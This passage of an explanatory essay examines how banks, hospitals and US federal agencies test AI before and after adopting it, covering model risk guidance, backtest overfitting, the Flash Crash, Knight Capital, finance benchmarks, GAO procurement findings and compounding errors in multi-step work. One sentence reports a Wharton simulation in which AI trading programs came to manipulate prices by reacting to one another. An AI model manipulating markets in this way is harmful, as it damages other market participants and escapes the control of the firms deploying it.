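In the next survey, in 2026, 86% of 196 firms used AI, and generative AI accounted for 56% of their systems, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned against close comparison with 2024 because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed, but these changes are unlikely to explain most of the large rise in generative AI's share.

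Among the 105 firms that answered the full survey in 2026, 80% had deployed AI agents and 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. The 2% reported in 2024 was a share of uses rather than firms, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

Most of the growth seems to have been in less important work. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms rated 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning that an error could seriously affect the business or its customers, down from 16% in 2024. The number of such systems still rose, so the total must have more than doubled, partly because more firms answered the survey.

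Regulators in other countries publish less information of this kind. In *Beware the gap* (2024), Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, counted 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, insurers and other firms. Of these uses, 57% were less than two years old or still in development, and nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. US regulators have begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters story cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Examination results are confidential, so outsiders will not see individual banks' answers.

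### How banks check their models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk management", known as SR 11-7. Banks' risk models had failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, and the guidance described how a bank should check a model before and after it starts using it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 but kept the main steps.

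Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank first records the model in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand their risks. It then works out how material the model is, based on its purpose and the size of the loan portfolio it affects. A model that prices every mortgage needs much closer checking than one that forecasts demand at a few branches.

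The developers test the model on borrowers whose records they did not use to build it, preferably from a later period. Validators then examine the theory, data and assumptions behind the model, and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Banks normally do this before they first use the model. A bank with an urgent need can start earlier, but the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime.

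The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means review by critics with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. After launch, the bank keeps comparing the model's predictions with results, because its customers and the economy will change. If defaults drift too far from the forecast, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or adjust its output by hand.

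This is a much better system than a hospital switching on a sepsis model and waiting for a university to test it, but it can still fail. JPMorgan approved a new model for measuring trading risk in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared. The bank's own investigation (2013) found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which roughly halved the measured volatility. The trading unit, which was over its risk limit and had pressed for quick approval, later lost about $6 billion. The model was not AI, but reviewers who give in to such pressure would probably miss errors in a more complicated model too.

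The 2026 revision may weaken the system, though it is too early to tell. The guidance now applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Banks may keep validating their models as before, because they lose money on bad ones whatever the guidance requires.

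### Why fraud and credit models are easier to test

When someone uses a stolen card, the owner usually notices and complains within weeks, so the bank learns which payments its fraud model should have stopped. A lender waits longer, often a year or two, to learn which borrowers have stopped paying. In both cases the outcome is a yes or a no, and a large bank collects a great many such outcomes.

If a model predicts that 2% of 100,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect 2,000 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone will rarely move that number by more than about 90. A count of 2,300 would therefore be strong evidence that the model underestimates defaults. The bank can also run a new model in the background on the same applications as the old one, and compare the two before relying on the new one.

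Software that looks for money laundering is much harder to test than software that looks for fraud. A bank that reports a suspicious customer to the authorities seldom learns whether the customer was a criminal, and cardholders don't report missed laundering as they do missed fraud. The 2024 British survey grouped money laundering and fraud together in one of the areas where firms thought AI helped them most. Firms probably have far better evidence that it helps with fraud than that it helps with laundering.

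Lenders don't always adopt a model that tests well. American law requires them to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. A lender may therefore keep a simple points table if it can't turn the output of a more complex model, even one that predicts default better, into reasons that would satisfy a court. In the 2024 survey, though, 81% of firms using AI had some method for explaining it, most often a ranking of inputs by importance.

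### Where the tests fail

Trading models have plenty of data, but the data is easy to misuse. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. In *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum Reliability in the Real World*, an account of a talk by the Chicago business professor Bradford Levy, Etchepare warns that relying on a good backtest means assuming that past patterns will last.

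Some of the patterns were never real, because researchers can try many strategies on the same data and keep the best, which will look good even if none of them works. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), by David Bailey and colleagues, calculates how quickly this happens. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates. Investors generally regard an annual ratio of 1 as good. With five years of data, the estimated ratio for a worthless strategy is centred on zero, with a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of 45 independent tries, which a computer can run in a morning, will on average be about 2.2 standard errors above zero, a ratio of almost exactly 1.

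Other patterns are real but fade once people trade on them. If a model finds that certain shares rise after good earnings news, and enough investors buy those shares at once, the price adjusts before most of them can profit. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tried to separate the two problems in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), which followed 97 signals that academics had found to predict share returns. After the original data ended but before publication, returns were 26% lower than in the original studies, and after publication they were 58% lower. The 26% drop is an upper limit on how much of the original result came from searching the data too hard, and much of the further drop probably came from investors trading on the papers.

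A language model trained on text written up to 2026 may "predict" 2023 share prices well because that text describes what happened to them. Epic's sepsis model had the same fault, since information about the answer had leaked into its inputs. The cleanest test is to wait and see how well the model predicts prices from after its training ended.

Credit models have a different gap in their data, because a lender sees repayments only from people it lent to. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, accepts 6,000, and sees 120 of those borrowers, or 2%, default. It doesn't know whether 5% or 50% of the 4,000 people it turned away would have defaulted. If the true figure was 5%, the lender turned away 3,800 people who would have repaid. It can look up how rejected applicants did with other lenders, though those loans may have had different rates or amounts. It could also lend to a random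 sample of the people it would normally reject. That gives the best answer but costs money, since some of them won't repay.

Rare crises are hard to test for because a bank may hold records on millions of borrowers but only one or two recessions. In a recession many people lose their jobs at once, so defaults stop being independent and the range of 90 either way in the earlier example becomes far too narrow. A lending model built on data from the calm years after 2010 could have passed every test until the pandemic. In a Bank of England survey in 2020, about a third of banks said Covid had made their machine-learning models perform worse.

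A bank's own tests also can't show what will happen if its rivals use the same model. Imagine ten banks whose models each fail badly in one year out of a hundred. If the banks share one model, it will fail at all ten in the same year once a century, whereas ten models that fail independently will practically never do so. Each bank's validation report could look the same in both cases. In 2024 the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that British firms named, up from 18% in 2022. DIGIT's figure of 79% for 2026 is the three largest providers' share of cloud and computing relationships, so it indicates how many firms an outage could hit rather than how many would make the same wrong decision.

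The Bank of England has started to study the second danger with simulations that focus on "herding", in which many programs buy or sell together, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which it denied. Herding doesn't require a shared supplier. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs came to manipulate prices by reacting to one another, without communicating.

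### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Finance learned some of this from conventional software. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. At one point the Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators traced the fall to an investment fund that was using an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

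Some researchers and the exchange dispute how much the fund was to blame. But the algorithm did what its designers intended, and testing it alone on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong. Regulators responded with automatic trading pauses for individual shares, and later with limits on how far a share price can move within a few minutes. These rules restrict the damage without anyone having to predict which program will cause it.

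Regulators also required brokers to have controls to stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. This rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight had to sell itself within months. According to the regulator's order against the firm (2013), a technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, a setting used by the new code activated a function that Knight had abandoned years before, and the system made about four million trades while handling 212 customer orders. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. In 2014 regulators required exchanges and other central market systems to test their software more thoroughly, but that rule didn't cover most brokers, including firms like Knight.

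### Generative AI and agents

The American guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It expects banks to decide for themselves what controls such systems need. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework suggests judging a system by what it can do if it goes wrong, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a powerful model that only drafts internal documents.

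The framework also notes that these systems can give different answers to the same question and that suppliers keep changing them, which makes a single validation before launch less useful. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the framework sets no requirements for banks. Most of the framework's advice is about what a bank "may" do.

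A bigger difficulty is that much of what generative AI produces has no clear outcome to count, such as whether a loan is repaid. A research memo can be useful despite a wrong number, and getting every number right doesn't make it useful. Testers therefore rely on experts to write questions and mark the answers.

Vals AI, which ran the comparison of legal research tools, tested AI agents on financial analysis in its *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025). Experts wrote 537 questions about companies, ranging from looking up a figure to building a financial model, and the agents could search the web and official company filings. The best model in the first results, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. Anthropic reported 55% for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Both are now well out of date, and current models surely do better, but firms were already adopting generative AI when the best systems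 failed about half of these questions.

Two newer benchmarks, both called *FrontierFinance*, set harder tasks. *FrontierFinance* (2026), published in August, covers six kinds of investment research and marks long answers against criteria written by experts. It found that the tools around a model affected the results as much as the model did. A bank that connects a high-scoring model to its own data and software may therefore get quite different results, so it needs to test the model in that setup. Agents had the most room to improve at searching broadly for suitable investments and analysing whole economies. The other *FrontierFinance* (2026), published in April, has agents build the five main kinds of spreadsheet model that bankers use to price takeovers and loans. These are hard to get right because a mistake in one part can spread through the whole calculation.

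None of these three benchmarks measures how an agent performs when it handles customers' money repeatedly. Li and colleagues' repeated business tasks come closer, and even Claude Opus 5 failed more than half of them at least once. A bank that handles a million payments a day can't accept a failure rate near that without further checks.

Most firms seem to agree. By DIGIT's figures, no more than 9% of firms in the 2026 British survey used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Only 16% used agents to communicate with customers automatically. Agents were most commonly used for office productivity and writing code. According to the Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades. The industry has let conventional algorithms place orders for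 decades, so its caution is about this particular technology rather than automation in general.

Yet 46% of the firms that answered the full survey had agents that could carry out actions within set rules. While 94% had a company-wide AI policy, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, which are basic steps in managing any older model. Firms also know little about many of the systems they use. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight reports that only 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for their own, and that 81% relied on assurances and contracts instead. More than half said it was hard to apply model risk management to a supplier's model. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so some of the unfamiliar systems may be fraud detectors, which a bank can still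 test by counting frauds. But when a bank buys a language model, it often can't see how the model works and has no outcomes to test it against.

Britain now directly oversees four big technology suppliers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. That oversight concerns whether their services will keep running, so banks won't learn from it how often a model is wrong.

The firms' own ratings could also understate what is at stake, because a coding agent looks like a productivity tool. An error in a draft program is harmless as long as someone catches it, but an error that reaches a bank's working systems can cause large losses. Knight lost its $460 million through a faulty software update, not a bad trading decision. A bank that forbids agents to trade but lets them change its trading software still depends on how well it tests the changes.

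## Why do institutions buy AI before testing it?

Institutions often buy AI before testing it because a good test takes time, money and experts, while the AI itself may cost almost nothing or arrive in a software update. American military leaders have also told staff to start using new models within weeks. Buying first can be the right choice if the institution starts small, records what goes wrong and can easily stop. But in 2026, auditors examined AI purchases at four US federal agencies and found that none systematically recorded what it learned.

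### Where a test could fit into a purchase

In an orderly purchase, the institution first decides what it needs, including what error rate it will accept. It then invites proposals, tries the products on its own cases and signs a contract that lets it keep testing. Once staff use the system, the institution compares the results with its original requirements.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how agencies miss these chances to test. The auditors examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the responsible officials. They chose the 13 for variety, so the cases can't show how common each problem is.

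Institutions sometimes acquire AI without having stated a need for it. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. The Pentagon first paid for Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible, and officials later found that they couldn't hold suppliers to account. Without a stated requirement, testers can't tell whether 60% accuracy is a promising start or a failure.

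Even when an agency knows what it needs, it may not know how to test for it. VA officials buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to decide how to compare proposals because they had too few technical experts. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, told GAO that universal tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

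GAO grouped officials' most common complaints into six areas: testing, access to experts, requirements and contract terms, rights over data and intellectual property, slow purchasing procedures, and costs. All five agencies that GAO asked, including the Department of Commerce, had trouble in every area.

Slow contracting can leave an agency unable to require tests of the AI it buys. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, so officials look for shortcuts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. It couldn't meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it ordered through an existing one. That limited the terms FEMA could add about AI, so it couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

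Agencies also lost evidence that they already had. Another FEMA tool searched aerial images for buildings that disasters had damaged. Staff noticed that it struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record, and FEMA kept using the supplier for another 12 months. (It has since retired the tool.)

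VA made better use of a trial. It tried software called SoKat, which searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, and dropped it in January 2023, before it went into full use, because the improvement didn't justify the cost. But VA also didn't record what it had learned, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons, and all four have agreed to change this.

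Maven's managers learned from experience to give several suppliers small contracts and try their products before making larger purchases. They have also been adding performance requirements to later contracts. But by then the military was already using the software in combat.

### What the federal rules require

The government does have rules on testing. Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memo M-25-22 from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), says agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable", test products when they evaluate proposals. GAO's summary of the memo says agencies are only encouraged to do this. On either reading, an official in a hurry can decide that a test isn't practicable.

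The memo sets stricter rules for after the purchase. Contracts must let the agency check performance regularly, for example every three months. Any independent check must use data the agency has chosen. That data should resemble the cases the system handles in real use, and the supplier should not be able to see it. This amounts to local validation, and a hospital that had followed the same rule could have found the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model years earlier.

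The memo encourages, but does not require, agencies to make suppliers meet a performance standard before installing a new version. An agency could therefore test one language model carefully and be using a different one a few months later. The memo also exempts national security systems and the intelligence agencies, so it doesn't cover military targeting. All 44 contracts in GAO's review are older than the memo, so the review can't show whether the memo has led to more testing.

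### Nearly free offers

In August 2025, GSA began announcing AI deals under OneGov, its programme for negotiating government-wide prices. It offered each agency ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic's Claude also cost $1 and was available to all three branches of government, including the courts, while Google's Gemini cost 47 cents. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Many of these people may never have used them.

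An official who has paid $1 for a product will find it hard to justify spending $100,000 to test it, although it makes more sense to compare the cost of testing with the harm that errors could do. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations can also bring AI into existing systems without triggering a review.

Testing an AI product can cost more than buying it. *Buy SI*, a November 2026 price list from GSA, includes USAi, a suite for evaluating models. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI.) Agencies pay a platform fee and usage costs for USAi, but 47 cents for Gemini. GSA does advise agencies to run a pilot with a small group of users before buying on a large scale.

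The best defence of the cheap offers is that they are a kind of pilot. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said in GSA's announcement of OpenAI's new terms that agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". That is a good reason for a cheap trial. But a useful trial limits the number of users and defines failure in advance, so giving access to millions of people looks more like adoption.

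Two of the companies have since ended their $1 offers. Since 1 October 2026, agencies have paid for ChatGPT by the token, a small unit of text, at a 50% discount that lasts 27 months. Anthropic switched to similar terms with a 40% discount. Neither deal has a minimum purchase, so an agency can stop paying at any time. However, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that costs are hard to predict when customers pay by use. Google has kept its price at 47 cents, and its offer now runs until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

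GSA says that its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. Agencies would probably never have spent much of this money, since few would have bought licences for nearly everyone at full price. Still, an official might prefer buying to testing because they can announce a large saving from a discount immediately, while nobody sees the mistakes that a test prevents.

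### AI inside software the institution already has

A hospital or bank may acquire AI when the supplier of its records system or office software adds an AI feature and someone switches it on. Nobody has to make a separate decision to buy it or choose between products, so there is no obvious moment to test it.

Most American hospitals already use generative AI built into their health record systems, and most British financial firms rely on suppliers' assurances about the AI they buy.

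OMB's memo exempts AI that is part of a "common commercial product", such as a word processor. To qualify, the product must be widely available to the public and have substantial uses besides AI. An exemption makes sense for tools like spellcheckers, but both conditions concern the product rather than the harm a mistake could do. A writing assistant in ordinary office software could be exempt whether an official uses it to polish an invitation or to summarise the evidence in a benefits case.

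The memo also suggests that agencies consider requiring suppliers to notify them before adding AI features. This would at least give agencies time to decide whether a feature needs testing.

Bundled AI isn't necessarily less reliable than AI bought separately. A supplier with hundreds of customers can do more testing than any one of them, and it can correct a fault for all of them at once. Epic had both advantages, but a university still had to show how badly its first sepsis model performed.

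### Orders from above

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Under the strategy, a "primary procurement criterion" for future models is whether suppliers can deliver them fast enough for the military to deploy them within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026).

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy calls for the removal of "blockers" to several things, including "test and evaluation". This could mean obstacles to testing, but the same sentence also mentions "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing rules are among the blockers. Hegseth described such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences"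 in remarks published by Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education.

Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI now face a review that could change their funding. A commander may therefore have to defend an exercise's budget for leaving out a tool that works badly, but not for including an untested one. The strategy behind this review also bases funding decisions mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much those systems help their missions. Measuring how much a system helps could account for its errors, but usage is much easier to count.

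The rule on exercises could also lead to more testing, since discovering that a system fails is far safer in an exercise than in a war. The strategy calls for criteria for "robust experimentation". Whether the rule helps will depend on whether officers record failures and can report them without losing money.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures. It also requires testing, and gives officials the same 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for it.

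The 30-day target for deploying new models comes from the Pentagon's January strategy, as do the waivers and the review of exercises. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that NSPM-11 mandates deployment within a month, but the memorandum contains no such deadline.

Their main criticism, that the Pentagon has too little capacity to test models, is more convincing. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but it did not expand its staff and facilities for evaluating models to match. It also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry don't oppose faster purchasing, and think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They argue that hurried testing will slow adoption in the end, because soldiers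 come to distrust a model and work around it if nobody knows how it fails.

### Who pays for a test that helps everyone

Suppose a thorough test of an AI scribe costs $500,000, and 100 hospitals would each save $50,000 by learning which product to avoid. Together they would save $5 million, ten times the cost of the test. But a hospital that pays for the test alone spends $500,000 to save $50,000. If another hospital pays and publishes the results, the rest save the same amount for free. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for the test.

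The supplier could pay for the testing and spread the cost over all its customers, but it would then be paying the people who judge its product. This already happens in American cloud security, where ProPublica reports that the firms that assess cloud services for the government are paid by the companies they assess. According to a former government reviewer, two of these firms recommended a Microsoft product that they had been unable to examine fully. One of the firms denied this, and GSA says that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. Tests of AI reliability would face the same problem.

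A central buyer can pay for testing instead. GSA runs the leading models through performance tests for USAi, partly to find out whether new versions justify their higher prices, and many agencies can benefit from the results. Large customers can also make testing a condition of sale. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which is about AI in poorer countries, argues that governments would create steady work for local evaluators by requiring independent evaluations in big contracts.

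Buyers could also share the test results they already have. Under OMB's memo, a contract must not stop an agency from disclosing a supplier's test results internally. The memo doesn't extend this protection to publishing the results, so a hospital outside the government might never see them.

Shared tests can't cover everything a buyer needs to know, because some of it is local. Epic's newer sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. The problem of who pays for testing also explains why small hospitals buy AI before testing it much better than it explains why the Pentagon does, because the Pentagon, with about three million personnel, would get most of the benefit of any test it paid for.

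### The case for buying first

Test results can go out of date before anyone acts on them. If a contract takes two years to award, a model that was new when the process began will be several generations old when staff first use it. Even critics of fast adoption have to rely on old results. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August 2026, cite a benchmark from April 2025 where leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures are weak evidence about the models the military was installing by August 2026.

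Real use also produces evidence that laboratory tests can't. Staff meet unusual cases, misunderstand instructions and find uses that no tester thought of. FEMA learned from its tool's users that the tool had trouble with dwellings. Part of the Pentagon's strategy is to learn this way, by giving operators new tools early, getting their feedback within days and having developers then release improved versions.

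Delay may also lead to deaths, which are easy to overlook because nobody can say who would have survived. Suppose a hospital thinks a new tool has an 80% chance of preventing ten deaths a year and a 20% chance of causing ten deaths a year. If a perfect test takes one year, waiting for it would lead to eight more deaths on average (0.8 × 10). Adopting the tool at once would lead to two more deaths on average (0.2 × 10) for each year the hospital would take to notice a harmful tool and remove it. Buying first is therefore better if the hospital would remove a harmful tool within four years, or within one year if the odds of benefit and harm were even.

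A military can make the same calculation about soldiers' lives, or about losing its lead over an enemy. Banning untested tools may also not stop staff from using them. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. Giving staff an official tool with some monitoring may be safer than leaving them to use unmonitored private accounts.

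These are good arguments, but the one about outdated tests is weaker than it looks, because the results go out of date much faster than the test. Once an institution has collected several thousand of its own cases with known answers, it can run each new model on them in a few days. Even the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves time for that, though not for a field trial. The first test is slow and expensive, and an institution that keeps putting it off will face the same delay with every new model.

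### When buying first works

The hospital example depends on how quickly the buyer would notice harm and stop using the AI. Many organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model for at least four years after the first bad results. Nobody has shown that the model caused deaths, but poor test results were not enough to make every customer switch.

Starting small limits the damage while still revealing many faults. Suppose a tool makes a serious error once in every 10,000 tasks. If 50 people each use it for 20 tasks a day, they will do 30,000 tasks in 30 days, with a 95% chance that the error occurs at least once. If three million people use it at the same rate, it will make 6,000 serious errors a day. The pilot is enough to find the fault, as long as someone checks the work closely and can recognise the error.

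An institution that can't install a tool everywhere at once can also choose at random which departments get it first. The University of Wisconsin's trial of AI scribes used staggered starts of this kind. Every group eventually gets the tool, and with little extra delay the institution can learn whether it helps by comparing early groups with late ones.

Buying before testing works badly when the buyer can't easily switch suppliers. In the early 2020s, Microsoft offered federal agencies a free security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks. ProPublica found that agencies which installed it were effectively locked in, because moving to a competitor after the free period would have been cumbersome and costly. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only aim was to meet an urgent government request.

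Staff can become dependent on a product even if the contract is easy to end. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing at George Washington University, said in a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her Claude account and its projects. She thinks the cheap OneGov deals created this kind of habit rather than technical lock-in, and that agencies should have secured their later terms at the start, while they could still turn the deals down. If a test reveals serious faults only after thousands of people have built their work around a product, managers will be tempted to explain the result away.

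In its memo, OMB tries to prevent lock-in with contract terms that let agencies take their data and models elsewhere. The Pentagon's strategy requires systems with replaceable parts, so that one supplier's model can replace another's. These measures make it easier to act on bad test results, but agencies still have to test the systems.

Using an AI system shows how reliable it is only if someone finds out what happened after it gave its answer. A bank learns which card payments were fraudulent, but a hospital that deletes the recordings of doctors' visits can't check what its AI scribe got wrong. Without such information, an institution can use a system for years and gain little evidence about its reliability, because most of the errors look like correct answers. A lack of complaints is especially poor evidence when the people harmed are outsiders who don't know that AI was involved. An institution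 that won't learn the outcomes has much more reason to test the system before buying it, using cases for which it already knows the answer.

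## How can splitting a task into parts hide weaknesses?

An institution that splits a job into steps can adopt AI sooner, because it can buy and test a tool for one step without waiting for a system that can do the whole job. But high scores on the separate steps are weak evidence that the whole job will go well, because errors build up from step to step and some arise only when one step passes its output to the next. European and American rules add to the problem by exempting some tools from testing requirements on the grounds that those tools only help with part of a decision.

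Suppose the staff of a disability benefits office transcribe interviews, extract facts from medical reports, look up the rules, summarise each case and decide the claim. It is hard for a supplier to show that its AI decides claims correctly, because officials disagree about hard cases and appeals take years. Splitting the task has a real advantage here, because a supplier can more easily show that its software transcribes speech well, and the office can check 500 transcripts against the recordings in a few weeks. The office may then buy tools to extract facts, look up rules and write summaries, without anyone regarding any of these purchases as automating the decision. Officials would then be deciding claims from summaries that AI wrote, based on facts that AI extracted.

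### How errors build up

If a task is split into ten steps that each go right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole task goes right 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Ten suppliers, one for each step, could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy while about a quarter of cases contained an error. For the whole task to go right 97% of the time, each step would have to go right 99.7% of the time.

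Errors are seldom independent, though. A blurred scan can defeat both the software that extracts the facts and the software that summarises them. If all ten steps failed on the same 3% of cases, the whole job would go right 97% of the time. If no two steps ever failed on the same case, 30% of cases would contain an error and only 70% would go right. Ten scores of 97% are therefore compatible with anything from 70% to 97% for the whole job, and the office can find the true figure only by testing the steps together. (These figures count every error as a failure. In practice some errors are harmless, and a later step may correct others.)

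Checking the work between steps can recover most of the loss. If a clerk checks every step and corrects 90% of the errors, each step is wrong only 0.3% of the time, and the whole job goes right 97% of the time. A single check at the end would do just as well if it also corrected 90% of the faulty cases. But someone reading a fluent summary is unlikely to notice that the software misread a date six steps earlier. If the final check corrects only half of the faulty cases, the whole job goes right 87% of the time.

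Although shared causes of error make the chain itself more reliable, they make checks less useful. When one language model checks another, both may misread the same handwriting. If the checks after each step catch only half of the errors for this reason, the chance of getting the whole job right drops from 97% to 86%. The checker's own accuracy score doesn't measure how useful a check is, so the office has to count how many of the tool's actual errors the check catches.

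### Why it can pay to leave out the checks

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, published in 1993, models work in which one bad step can ruin the rest. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, apply the idea to AI. In their model, a firm can give each step to a person, or let AI run several steps in a row while a person checks only the last output. If that output is wrong, the AI runs the whole chain again. If three steps have success rates of q₁, q₂ and q₃, the AI needs 1/(q₁q₂q₃) attempts on average. If each check takes time t, the person spends an average of t/(q₁q₂q₃) checking.

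Their worked example has these three steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered one at a time, the first two steps take less time if a person does them. A person could do the middle step in 6 units of time, while checking the AI's attempts until one succeeded would take 3.5/0.3, or 11.7. If the AI does only the last step, the total is 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4. But if the AI runs all three steps and the person checks only the last output, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. This is the fastest arrangement, even though the AI gets the middle step wrong 70% of the time.

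This works only if the person recognises every bad result, as the model assumes. In the example, the person sees about three bad results for every good one. If the person accepted 10% of the bad ones, 22% of accepted results would be wrong. The average cost would also fall, from 15.6 to 12.1, because the person would stop sooner. A manager who tracked only staff time would conclude that the process had improved.

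Demirer and colleagues also find that a small improvement in AI can suddenly change which arrangement is cheapest. An institution might spend a year checking the AI's work after every step, then install a slightly better model and drop several checks at once. Its records from that year would be of little use for estimating how often errors get through under the new arrangement.

Some evidence suggests that firms already arrange work this way. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in American occupations with ratings of what AI can do and records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. They took the order of the steps partly from business processes that practitioners had documented and partly from a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI did the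 neighbouring steps. But these records don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, and the steps may cluster because workers who open a chatbot for one step keep using it for the next.

Splitting a task can also bring benefits that a test of one step would miss. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. An official who no longer types up interviews could read the medical reports more carefully. But the employer may instead use the saved time to give each official more claims.

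### Errors between steps

Every step in a task can work as designed and the result can still be wrong. Suppose a child gets a rash while taking penicillin, and a nurse records an allergy. Thirty years later, software reads the record correctly and recommends a different antibiotic, as it should for someone with that allergy. But the entry is probably wrong. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 10% of American patients report a penicillin allergy, but fewer than 1% of people have one. Testing the software's advice against the record would reveal no mistake.

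The outdated database entry that press accounts blame for the Minab strike is the same kind of error. The second step treats the first step's good guess as fact. Passing on an entry's date and source along with its content would help, because the software could then prompt the doctor to ask about any allergy recorded in childhood.

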